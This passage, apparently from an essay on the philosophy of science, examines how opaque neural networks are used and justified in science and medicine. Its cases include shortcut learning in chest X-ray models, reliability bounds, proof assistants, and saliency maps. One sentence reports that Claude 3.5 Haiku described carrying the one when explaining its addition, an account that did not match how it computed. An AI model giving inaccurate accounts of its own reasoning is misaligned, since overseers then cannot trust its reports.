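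Similar failures occur when real weather breaks records. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang et al., 2025) compares the European centre's physical model with several leading learned ones. The physical model was consistently more accurate on record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and the learned models' errors grew with the margin by which the weather broke the record. Buijsman and Durán describe the same problem in climate modelling, where a network that had learned to stand in for part of a climate model failed when the sea surface was more than 4 degrees warmer than in its training data. The philosopher Suzanne Kawamleh attributes this failure to the network's lack of any representation of the physical processes. Her diagnosis seems too general, since Pangu-Weather responded correctly to several conditions unlike its training data. These models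 seem to follow the physics over a certain range, and tests of this kind are needed to find its limits.

### Race in X-rays

Researchers have a theory to compare the network with for planets and weather, but not for the case reported in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya et al., 2022). The study found that networks could tell from a chest X-ray which race a patient had reported, which radiologists cannot do. The networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99, including on X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied training data. The score is the probability that a network ranks a randomly chosen patient from a group above a randomly chosen patient from outside it, so guessing would score 0.5. As with networks that recognise a patient's sex in photographs of the retina, nobody had expected the information to be there. Race is also a social category, and no medical theory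 specifies what in a scan should vary with it.

The researchers tested several possible explanations. Body mass index, which should predict race if the groups differed in build, scored only 0.55. The diseases visible in the scans scored 0.61, as did breast density for mammograms. Denser bones absorb more X-rays and look brighter, so the researchers removed the brightest parts of the images, but the networks still scored about 0.95. The networks could also still recognise race when the researchers covered different regions of the image or filtered out either the fine detail or the broad shapes. Some could do so even in images so degraded that a person could not tell they were X-rays.

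These tests make it unlikely that any one listed factor explains the result, but they cannot rule out factors that were not on the list. William Lotter (2024) found, in two large collections of chest X-rays, that the settings used to take and process the images, such as brightness range and field of view, influence a network's prediction of race. These settings differed between groups of patients in the original data, so some of what the networks pick up may come from the hospital's imaging rather than the patient's body. Lotter does not claim that the settings explain the whole result.

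Duffy and colleagues (2022) found something similar with ultrasound videos of the heart. Their networks identified sex well but race poorly, scoring 0.63 to 0.71 for race. By changing the mix of ages and sexes in the training data, they could move that score anywhere between 0.53 and 0.85. A network can apparently predict race partly by recognising other things that happen to differ between the groups in its data. Nobody has yet fully explained how networks predict race from chest X-rays.

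A network's ability to predict a patient's race matters even when that isn't its task. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that disease classifiers that encode more information about age, sex and race tend to have larger differences in accuracy between groups. The researchers could correct these differences for one hospital's data, but the correction often didn't work at other hospitals.

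### Recognising the hospital

In *shortcut learning*, a network relies on a pattern that works in its training and test data but fails under the conditions that matter. John Zech and colleagues documented a clear case in 2018 in networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The researchers trained one network on pooled images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health in Maryland. Pneumonia appeared in 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai images, compared with about 1 per cent of those from the institutes. The network scored 0.931 on the scale just described when tested on new images from the same two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

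Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell whether an X-ray came from Mount Sinai or the National Institutes of Health more than 99.9 per cent of the time. One clue was the metal token that technicians lay in the corner of the image to mark left and right, which differed between hospitals. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every image from the institutes achieved an AUC of 0.861, without using anything about the patient's lungs.

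The drop in Indiana might have had other causes, such as different equipment or patients, so the researchers also changed the mix of training images. In some versions, pneumonia was ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, and in another it was equally common at both. The networks trained on uneven mixes did better on new images from the same two hospitals than the network trained on the even mix. They lost this advantage in Indiana, where the imbalance the researchers had created between the two hospitals didn't help predict pneumonia.

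## When a conclusion may be accepted without its reasons

The pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues trained worked well at the two hospitals that supplied its images and less well in Indiana. If its answers are good enough for her own patients, perhaps a doctor at one of those two hospitals can reasonably accept them without knowing how the network reaches them.

### The argument from reliability

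Everyone relies on some processes without understanding them. Someone who sees a cup on a table has good reason to believe it is there, although few people can explain how the brain recognizes a cup from light on the retina. In 1979 the philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it, even if the believer doesn't know how the process works. Philosophers call this view *reliabilism*.

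Juan Durán and Nico Formanek extended reliabilism to computers in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). Under their *computational reliabilism*, researchers may believe a result if the computation behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if no human could follow its steps. They list four kinds of evidence for such reliability. Researchers can verify and validate the program, which means checking that it solves its equations correctly and that its results agree with measurements. They can also test whether the results hold when the assumptions change, look at how similar methods have fared in the past, and ask experts.

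Durán and Formanek had simulations in mind, and their list gives less support to a trained network. Programmers can check whether a simulation solves its equations, but no equation specifies what the X-ray network's weights should be. The case for accepting the network's conclusions therefore depends almost entirely on tests against known diagnoses.

Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine already accepts treatments without knowing why they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin long before anyone knew its mechanism, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled explanation of why it helps. London argued that where knowledge of causes is patchy, a careful test of whether a treatment works is a better guide than a theory of why it should. In the 1980s, for example, many doctors expected the drugs encainide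 and flecainide to save lives after a heart attack, because they suppress irregular heartbeats that raise the risk of sudden death. In a trial reported in 1989, 7.7 per cent of patients on the drugs died within an average of ten months, compared with 3.0 per cent of those on a placebo.

If the comparison with drugs is fair, though, a network has to meet a high standard. The 1989 trial counted deaths, whereas a test of the X-ray network usually counts how often its output matches a label, and a network could match the labels very well without any patient living longer.

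### What a clean record proves

Suppose the X-ray network reads 3,000 scans and gets every one right. Its error rate p need not be zero, because a network that errs once in 10,000 scans would pass the same test about three times in four. If the cases are independent, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we can set this chance at 5 per cent:

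(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a model makes no errors on 3,000 test scans, the upper bound on its error rate is 0.1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a hospital that uses it to read 100,000 scans a year could still get 100 wrong. One error among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16 per cent, and lowering it to one in a million would take three million scans without an error.

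The argument from reliability is attractive because the calculation is the same whatever is inside the network. But the result depends heavily on where the scans come from. If only 60 of the 3,000 patients were children, the clean record bounds the error rate for children at about 5 per cent. A children's hospital that bought the network because of the 0.1 per cent bound could see an error rate fifty times as high, and this would be consistent with the test. The record gives no bound for a type of scanner that supplied none of the test images.

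In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) argues that a good record on test cases can't justify trust in a network by itself. One reason is underspecification, meaning that networks that test equally well may behave differently in use, as the 50 image classifiers did. Another is that many real quantities have *fat tails*, meaning that extreme cases are far more common than a bell curve would suggest. The 3/n bound still holds for fat tails because it only counts errors, but it ignores how serious they are. A model of river levels may be slightly off 3,000 times and then miss one flood that does more damage than all its other errors combined.

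Documented failures of this sort are easy to find. Learned weather models fell behind a physical one on record-breaking days, and an older case comes from hospitals. Epic, whose software stores patient records for many American hospitals, supplied a program that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The company had reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, but when Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the program on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan in 2021, it scored 0.63. It missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis while raising alarms on 18 per cent of all stays. Different definitions of sepsis may explain part of the gap between the scores. The program was a logistic regression, which is little more than a weighted sum of a patient's measurements, so simple models can fail in this way too.

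Opacity does make such a failure harder to diagnose. Doboszewski and Elder describe a network that estimated the amount of matter in a simulated universe, to within about 10 per cent, from the properties of a single galaxy. When researchers trained it on galaxies from one set of simulations, called IllustrisTNG, it failed on galaxies from another, called SIMBA. It also failed on IllustrisTNG galaxies when trained on SIMBA. Both sets are meant to describe the same real universe. Some difference between the simulations may have caused the failure, but nobody could easily tell which, because nobody knew what information the network had learned to use.

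### Thermometers, simulations and experts

People trust a thermometer without checking each reading, but Duede thinks this doesn't justify trusting a network in the same way. Radiation causes a Geiger counter's reading through a physical process. A particle knocks an electron loose in a gas, that electron frees others, and the cascade produces a charge that the device can measure. Users don't need to know the theory, just as seventeenth-century astronomers used telescopes without a good account of how lenses bend light. But a network's output comes from a function it learned, and no physical process of this kind ties that function to the disease.

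Scientists trust a simulation because they know the equations it solves, why its approximations work, and when they stop working. Nobody knows this about the rule that the X-ray network follows.

Duede also doesn't think we can trust a network as we trust an expert. A physicist who can't follow a proof may still believe the theorem because a respected mathematician proved it and other mathematicians reviewed the proof. Duede quotes the philosopher John Hardwig: "the chain of appeals to authority must end somewhere", and it has to end with a person who has the evidence. Even if a network has reasons for its answers, people can't inspect them, so an appeal to a network never reaches such a person.

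Duede takes the successes of neural networks as good evidence that scientists' trust in them can be justified. He expects the justification to come from a new source, experiments on the networks themselves.

He may overstate the contrast between networks and instruments. Alchemists used litmus to detect acids with no theory of acidity, so they too had only a record of past tests. But the colour of litmus depends on little besides acidity, so a modest number of tests covers most of the conditions that matter. An X-ray image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has a million pixels that can each vary, and the network may respond to any combination of them. A record of past tests is therefore weaker evidence for a network than for litmus, though experiments that show what the network ignores would reduce the difference.

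### What scientists still control

Besides errors, Humphreys worried that computers might push people out of the centre of science by representing the world in ways no human can interpret. Ratti calls this worry overstated. On his account, scientists control a method to the extent that they can check what it does against the standards of their field and trace how it works. How much control they need depends on what they want to achieve.

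Ratti's example is cancer research. A biologist may want to know the mechanism of a cancer, meaning which molecules act on which others and how the whole is organised. The best-performing models contain so many variables that nobody can translate them into such an account, so for this purpose the biologist has lost control. Another biologist may only want to sort tumours into types, and can compare the model's types with clinical and laboratory measurements, so in Ratti's view this biologist still has control.

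That seems right only if the comparison is demanding enough. Ratti gives shortcuts as an example of lost control, and the outputs of a network that relies on a shortcut match the measurements at hand. The biologist needs some cases in which either the shortcut feature or the disease is present without the other.

Ratti also points out that people make many decisions around the network, including what counts as good performance. Suppose two networks look for tumours. *Precision*, P, is the share of flagged cases that really are tumours, and *recall*, R, is the share of tumours that the network flags. A common score combines them:

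F = (1 + β²)·P·R / (β²·P + R)

| | Precision | Recall | F with β = 1 | F with β = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Network B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

The networks tie at β = 1. B is clearly better at β = 2, which gives recall more weight, and the order reverses at β = 0.5. Someone has to decide whether a missed tumour is worse than a false alarm, which cannot be determined by testing the networks.

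Opaque models are good at classifying but poor at explaining, so a field that adopts them may in turn drift towards questions about classification. Ratti thinks biologists can easily overlook this pressure. The models' track record wouldn't reveal it either, since predictions could keep improving while fewer people looked for mechanisms.

### Models that people can read from the start

Cynthia Rudin thinks that accepting a conclusion without its reasons is often unnecessary. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models* (2019), she argued that people who make serious decisions should use models they can understand. One of her examples is COMPAS, a program that estimates whether an offender will reoffend. On data from Broward County, Florida, a short rule did about as well as COMPAS. The rule predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier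 offences, and for anyone with more than three, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else. A defendant can see which part of the rule applied to him and dispute it.

Rudin also distrusts explanations that come from a second, simpler model. Journalists at ProPublica built a model that reproduced COMPAS's scores and depended on race. As Doboszewski and Elder recount, critics replied that this did not show how COMPAS itself works. The same difficulty arose with the staircase lamp, where two different networks gave identical answers.

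Her most contested claim is that readable models usually need not be less accurate. For data in tables it has held up fairly well. In 2025 Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven readable models with seven common alternatives on 20 tables of data. The readable ones have the form

prediction = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃) + …

so that a person can draw the effect of each variable as a curve. The researchers found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. Dold and Fahrion had reached a similar result in astronomy in 2022, where readable models produced catalogues of star clusters about as good as the existing ones. Opaque methods have improved too, however. Also in 2025, Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported that TabPFN, a transformer for tables of up to 10,000 rows, predicted better than the previous leading methods.

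The claim is much weaker for images and text. A single pixel of a scan, unlike a patient's age, means nothing by itself. Rudin helped to build a network that identifies a bird by matching parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs, so a person can see which beaks it compared. But a deep network still computes how similar the beaks are. No readable model comes close to today's networks at holding a conversation or predicting the shape of a protein. Building a readable model also takes more expert work, so it costs more even where accuracy is equal.

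### Independent methods that agree

Astronomers photograph black holes with the Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio dishes around the world that collects only a small part of the information a complete image would need. Many very different images fit the data, so the collaboration had several programs fill the gaps, each with its own assumptions about what an image may look like. The results favoured a ring for both the black hole in the galaxy M87 and the one at the centre of our own galaxy. The astronomers trust the ring but not the bright spots on it, because the positions of the spots depended on the program and its settings.

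Doboszewski and Elder argue that a neural network could join these programs on the same terms. Nobody would have to know how it works, provided that its results agreed with those of independent methods. Independence matters because it makes a shared error less likely. Suppose two methods each produce a false ring 5 per cent of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both will do so only 0.25 per cent of the time. If both rely on the same mistaken assumption, they may fail together 5 per cent of the time, in which case the second method's agreement adds no evidence.

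PRIMO, a machine learning method that produced an image of the M87 black hole twice as sharp as the original, does not fully meet this condition. Its developers trained it on 30,720 snapshots from simulations of hot gas around black holes. It learned how coarse and fine structure go together in the simulations, and used this to add detail that the telescope cannot resolve. But it worked from the same observations as the first image, and the simulations assumed a black hole mass that came partly from the earlier analysis, so its agreement with that analysis is weaker evidence than it seems.

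PRIMO does not use a deep network, and Doboszewski and Elder trace its opacity to the simulations. For the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, none of the simulations passes all 11 observational tests, and astronomers can't tell whether the fault lies in the physics, the numerical methods or one of the measurements. They have more confidence in the simulations of M87. PRIMO could also reconstruct test images of black holes after training on patterns of random blobs instead of simulations. But nobody has an independent check on the finest detail in the real image.

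For familiar phenomena, Doboszewski and Elder ask for less. The training data should cover a wide range of possibilities, and astronomers should keep track of biases and test the network against established results. A search for asteroids in the archive of the Hubble telescope comes close to meeting these conditions. In the first year, 11,482 volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails. A network trained on their work then reported 2,487 more, of which astronomers confirmed 1,701. Almost a third of the network's reports went unconfirmed, but the astronomers could still rely on the confirmed ones because they were trusting the whole procedure, in which the network was only the first step.

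This defence of opaque methods mostly covers work that people could also do by slower means. It extends to new kinds of work only where some other method can do them too. A radiologist can check whether the X-ray network is right about pneumonia, but could not have checked the networks that recognised race. Doboszewski and Elder also note that a wrong picture of a black hole is unlikely to do anyone serious harm. A prisoner whose sentence depends on a score may have a right to know the reasons for it, even if the score is reliable enough to believe.

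### Do people meet the same standard?

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues suspect that demands for explanation hold algorithms to a higher standard than people. A judge who refuses bail may explain that the defendant is likely to flee. Nobody asks what happened in the judge's brain, and the judge couldn't say. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that an explanation at the same level should be enough for an algorithm.

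Psychologists have good evidence that people's reports of their own reasons can be wrong. In a study Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right much more often than the one on the far left, but none of them mentioned its position. They praised the knit or the feel, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the one when explaining how it added.

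Uwe Peters replied in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (2022) that people who give a reason for a decision tend to act in line with it afterwards. Once the judge has cited the risk of flight, lawyers will bring it up for the next defendant, who faces the same charge but has a family and a steady job, and the judge will feel bound to be consistent. The stated reason may therefore be a good guide to the second decision even if it poorly describes how the judge made the first. An explanation of the X-ray network from a separate program has no such effect, because it doesn't change how the network treats the next scan.

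Language models are a less clear case, since what they write affects what they write next. A model that has stated a rule may follow it for the rest of a conversation. But it will usually start the next conversation without that text, whereas a judge keeps the same memory and reputation from one case to the next.

Even without Peters' argument, the same test score can justify less trust in a network than in a person. An examiner who passes a medical student after 100 questions assumes a lot about her, for example that she knows a scanner's label isn't part of the lung. Those assumptions come from long experience with people and aren't justified for a network, so a network needs more tests and different kinds of tests.

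### Proofs that nobody can survey

Some answers need no track record because anyone can check them individually. A person who claims that 8,051 is 83 × 97 may have found the factors by calculation, by luck or with a network, but anyone can confirm the claim by multiplying for a minute. A mathematical proof makes it possible to confirm harder claims too, as long as somebody can check the proof.

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, and computers spent more than a thousand hours testing them, which was more work than anyone could check by hand.

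Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that mathematicians had always been able to survey a proof, but that for the four-color theorem they were relying on the outcome of an experiment with a machine. He imagined a brilliant Martian mathematician called Simon, whose results become so hard that he stops proving them. His colleagues, impressed by his record, begin to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought appealing to a computer was much the same. Paul Teller answered in 1980 that surveying a proof is how people check it, not what makes it a proof, so a computer merely gives them another way of checking.

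Later work on proof assistants strengthened Teller's side. A proof assistant is a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs so exactly that a small piece of software, the kernel, can check whether each step follows from the rules of logic. Georges Gonthier completed a version of the four colour proof in the proof assistant Coq in 2005. Anyone who accepts the result now has to trust the kernel and the computer it runs on, but not Appel and Haken's programs. Lean is a more recent proof assistant. If its kernel accepts a proof, it makes no difference whether a professor, a network or Simon wrote it.

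Someone also has to check that the formal theorem is the intended one. For whole numbers from 0 upwards, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, so 2 − 3 + 3 is 3. A person who forgets this convention may prove a theorem that only looks like the intended one.

A checked proof can also leave the reason unclear. The first n odd numbers always add up to n². For example, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. One can prove this by checking that it is true for n = 1, then showing that adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, to n² gives (n + 1)². A proof assistant would accept this, but many readers still wonder why odd numbers should make squares. A drawing of n rows of n dots helps. To get the next larger square, we add a row of n, a column of n and one dot in the corner, which makes 2n + 1 dots, the next odd number. Gonthier's proof leaves no reasonable doubt about the four colour theorem, but a mathematician who wants to know why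 four colours are enough still faces hundreds of separate cases.

### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. The manuscripts came from an evaluation in which the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof.

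OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts less than 24 hours after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected the other two. It also reports that OpenAI revised 14 more to fix proofs, statements or citations. These 17 papers are 2.4 per cent of the total, but that isn't an error rate, because mathematicians hadn't had time to read most of the others.

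Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable. Most have no Lean proof, however, and he is concerned that some of these may contain serious errors. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve, which readers need to see to judge how reliable it is.

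For the results without a Lean proof, a mathematician is in a worse position than Duede's physicist. The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and there is no human author to defend the argument in a seminar. When OpenAI released an earlier batch in August, it promised in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* to "take responsibility for their correctness". Readers can therefore take complaints to the company, but they still can't question a person who thought of the proof.

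A Lean proof does not settle everything either. Experts told Scientific American that two of the August results used ideas from recent papers without proper credit, which no proof assistant checks. In September OpenAI published a paper with a Lean proof, presenting a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the paper and the Lean proof do not match. Hansen believes that the Lean code does contain a solution, though not the one in the paper, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. Lean has therefore checked a different argument from the one the paper explains, so a mathematician who studied only the paper might understand its argument without knowing whether it is correct.

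Readers disagree about how much the October manuscripts explain. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told reporters that he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten in Chile found that the ones he looked at cited other authors better than before. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of their own favourite problems. OpenAI published shortened accounts of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 families.

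In late October the company announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework that physicists use to describe particles, rests on sound mathematics. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it. Until the proof is released, other mathematicians have no certificate or argument to examine, and are being asked to accept the result almost entirely on authority.

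Mathematicians have had more success explaining a result from earlier in 2026. A model found a way to place points in the plane so that more pairs lie exactly one unit apart than most experts had thought possible. According to OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*, outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. They could do this because a proof, even a badly written one, contains every step its conclusion depends on. A radiologist trying to explain the X-ray network's conclusions has to start from only its weights, which contain no argument about lungs.

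## How reasons have been recovered from opaque models

Nobody can read an argument about lungs in the weights of the X-ray network, but researchers may still use its predictions to decide where to look for one. In 2023 Duede argued that opacity does no harm when people use a network only in this way. He relies on an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which scientists arrive at a hypothesis, and the context of justification, in which they show that it is right. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring shape while dozing by the fire, when he pictured a snake biting its own tail. Chemists did not need to examine the dream, because they could test the ring structure in the laboratory.

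Duede argues that a network can take the place of the dream. Its predictions only have to be good enough to make one line of research look more promising than another. But a doctor who treats a patient because the network flagged the scan is using the output as a finding, and Duede agrees that opacity is a problem in that case.

### A theorem about knots

Duede's first case comes from mathematics. A knot is a closed loop in space, and two knots count as the same if someone could deform one into the other without cutting it. Mathematicians tell knots apart by *invariants*, quantities that such deformation leaves unchanged. One is the signature σ, a whole number that comes from algebra. Others come from geometry, because the space around most knots has a natural curved shape with a definite volume. Davies, Veličković and colleagues suspected that the two kinds of invariant were connected but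 did not know how (*Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, 2021).

They trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 neurons to predict the signature from a list of geometric measurements. It was right for 78 per cent of the knots in the test set, against a baseline of 25 per cent, and was never off by more than 2. To find out which measurements it relied on, they calculated

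rᵢ = average over all knots of |∂L/∂xᵢ|

where L is the loss and ∂L/∂xᵢ is its slope with respect to measurement xᵢ. Three measurements stood out, and a new network that received only those three did equally well.

All three describe a tube around the knot. If we cut the tube's surface open and lay it flat, we get a parallelogram. One side, λ, runs once along the knot, and the other, μ, runs once around it. Treating the sides as complex numbers, with λ along the real axis, the mathematicians combined the three measurements into a quantity that they called the natural slope:

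slope = Re(λ/μ) = λ·Re(μ)/|μ|²

Re means the real part, so the slope is zero when the parallelogram is a rectangle. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, give the example of a 12-crossing knot with λ = 27.72 and μ = −1.28 + 0.51i. Its slope is −18.6, which is fairly close to twice its signature of −8. The same holds for most knots, and a simple linear model that used only the slope predicted the signature as accurately as the original network.

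Their first conjecture was that the difference between 2σ and the slope is never more than a constant times the volume, plus another constant. Several large collections of knots agreed with it. The mathematicians then built knots from braids specifically to break the conjecture, and succeeded. The theorem they eventually proved is

|2σ − slope| ≤ c·vol/inj³

Here vol is the volume, c is a constant, and inj is the injectivity radius, which measures how much room there is at the tightest point outside the tube.

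The proof also explains why the slope and the signature are related. Every knot is the edge of some surface, as a wire loop is the edge of a soap film. The mathematicians showed how to build a surface that twists around the knot about as often as the slope indicates, without being too complicated. An older theorem by Gordon and Litherland gives the knot's signature as half the twisting of any surface that has the knot as its edge, plus a correction that is small if the surface is simple.

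Belief in the theorem depends only on this proof, so it would be unaffected if the network turned out to have been wrong about every knot. Duede considers the objection that the slopes rᵢ already interpreted the network. He replies that they concern only its inputs, which were never opaque, and that the researchers could have found the same three measurements by trying out combinations. This is a good answer about justification, but not about discovery. From the 78 per cent alone, the mathematicians would have known that there was something to find, but not where to look. The network became much more useful once they knew a little about what it relied on.

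### Aftershocks

A large earthquake changes the stress in the rock around it, which sets off smaller earthquakes. In *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes* (2018), DeVries, Viégas and colleagues used a neural network to predict where these aftershocks would occur. According to Scientific American, they divided the surroundings of each main shock into cells 5 kilometres to a side, gave the network the change in stress at the centre of each cell, and had it estimate the probability of an aftershock there. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, the network scored 0.85 and the usual criterion, Coulomb stress change, scored 0.58.

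They then looked for known physical quantities that varied with the network's predictions. According to the abstract on Harvard FAS Research Computing's page *deep learning of aftershock patterns*, three quantities each accounted for more than 98 per cent of the variation in those predictions. One was the von Mises criterion, which engineers use to estimate when a metal will give way. Duede argues that it does not matter whether the network represents any of these quantities internally, because geophysicists can justify a theory that includes them as they would any other theory, from physical principles and from its predictions.

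Duede also writes that geophysicists had not considered these quantities relevant before, which is wrong. As Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, point out, the same research group had published scores of about 0.85 for the same quantities in 2017. Mignan and Broccardo also replaced the network, which had 13,451 adjustable numbers, with a single neuron that had two. Given just one of the stress quantities, the neuron scored 0.85 as well. They got 0.86 without using stress at all:

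P = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), with z = 10.18 − 2.32·log r + 1.16·log d

Here r is the distance from the rupture and d is the fault's average slip, both in metres. For a slip of 1 metre, P is 0.71 at a distance of 10 kilometres and 0.20 at 100 kilometres. These are not real-world chances, because the training set contained equal numbers of cells with and without aftershocks. Of the cells that the formula rated above 0.5, only 5.4 per cent had an aftershock, and the deep network did no better.

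Brendan Meade, senior author of the 2018 study, published a reply in *Nature*. Mignan (2019), in *Forecasting aftershocks*, argues that deep networks suit data such as images or waveforms, whereas the data here were a table with 12 input columns and one column for whether a cell had an aftershock. Mignan suspects that Coulomb stress would also score about 0.85 under the assumption that the main shock releases all the stress in the region, but he calls this speculation. Similarly, in *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (2026), a network's advantage over a linear model disappeared once the linear model had a separate baseline for each cell.

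Duede's general point still holds, since nobody has to trust the network to test a theory of aftershocks. But this is a poor example of discovery, because the researchers already had the quantities that the network pointed to. It is also unclear whether they learned why aftershocks occur where they do. Stress changes are largest near the rupture, so a formula based on stress and one based on distance make much the same predictions, and comparing their scores can't show which is the cause.

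### What a saliency map can show

A radiologist would like to know which parts of a scan led to the network's verdict. A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of an output that a separate method produces afterwards, and the best-known kind for images is the saliency map. It gives each pixel xᵢ the value

sᵢ = |∂(score)/∂xᵢ|

If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the pneumonia score by 0.002, the slope for that pixel is 0.2. A computer can calculate the slopes for all million pixels in one pass, using the same method that calculates slopes for the weights during training, and display them as bright and dark areas.

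A slope describes only what a small change would do, so a map can miss what matters. Suppose the scan has two spots, x₁ and x₂, and either one is enough to make the network certain:

score = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

When both spots are fully present, the score is 1, and a small change to either spot doesn't affect it. Both slopes are therefore zero and the map is blank, even though removing both spots would lower the score to 0.

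Plain saliency maps also look noisy, so researchers invented variants that produce cleaner pictures. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several of them with what they called sanity checks. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This should change any map that reflects what the network has learned. Plain gradient maps did change, but those from a popular method called guided backpropagation stayed much the same. In another check, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels, and some methods still produced sensible-looking maps. The methods that failed these checks were largely picking out edges in the image. People who saw a bird's outline in the map assumed that the network had recognised the bird, but the outline came from the photograph.

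Later researchers have argued that the outcome of these checks depends partly on the task, and passing them shows only that the map depends on the weights. A better test is to change the image and see how the output changes. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) describes how DeGrave and colleagues did this in 2021 with networks that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays. The saliency maps highlighted, among other things, the markers that distinguish left from right. When the researchers swapped these markers between positive and negative images, the outputs changed far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size, so the maps had been faithful. But the maps highlighted markers and cloudy areas of lung in the same way, and the researchers could tell that the markers were spurious only because they knew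 what radiologists look for.

Oh and Jin conclude from such cases that even a perfectly reliable model with a perfectly faithful explanation would not establish how the phenomenon itself works. People test reliability by comparing the model's predictions with what happens, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model, so neither test examines how the phenomenon works. For example, the counting and differencing networks are both right about the staircase lamp in all four cases, but a faithful description of either network doesn't reveal how the lamp is wired.

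They apply this to how patients lie for an X-ray. If sick patients lay differently from healthy ones in every hospital, a network could detect posture instead of disease and still pass every test on new data. To catch this, someone would have to add signs of disease to an image without changing the posture, or find a ward where everyone lies the same way. Both methods require knowledge about patients that the network does not contain.

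The argument is sound as an objection to treating a faithful map as proof of a mechanism. The map could still be some evidence for one, since most scientific evidence is also compatible with more than one mechanism. Oh and Jin accept that such explanations can suggest hypotheses, provided people support them with other knowledge.

### Men's and women's eyes

Eye doctors were not known to be able to tell a man's retina from a woman's in a photograph. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported a network that could, trained on photographs from 284,335 patients. It scored 0.97 for sex on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. In 2021 Edward Korot and colleagues confirmed that retinal photographs contain information about sex, using a network that was right about 87 per cent of the time on photographs from the same source as its training data. On photographs from another source, it was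 right for 85 per cent of healthy eyes but only 69 per cent of eyes with disease at the fovea, the part of the retina that gives the sharpest vision. The researchers took this drop as a sign that the fovea is important to the network's predictions.

Saliency maps in the first study had highlighted the optic disc, the blood vessels and the macula, the area around the fovea. These are the main landmarks of any retina, so the maps did not show how they differ between the sexes.

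In 2023, Parsa Delavari and colleagues trained their own network, studied maps of what it responded to, and listed 14 possible differences between men's and women's retinas. They then measured these differences in a separate set of photographs, without using the network, and nine were statistically significant. They tested those nine on a third set, and five held up. In men, the vessels were longer in total and had more branches and more branching points. The vessels also covered more of the upper outer part of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

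The repetition matters because the researchers had tried so many ideas. At the usual threshold, a difference that doesn't exist has a 1 in 20 chance of passing one test but only a 1 in 400 chance of passing two independent ones, so it is unlikely that all five are accidents.

Finally, they taught the signs to 26 ophthalmologists. Before training, the doctors did no better than chance at telling the sexes apart, and afterwards they did much better. People had therefore recovered from a network something they could see for themselves. The tests showed that the five differences exist in people, but not that the network uses them, and nobody has explained why men's retinal vessels should be longer.

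### From a network to a formula

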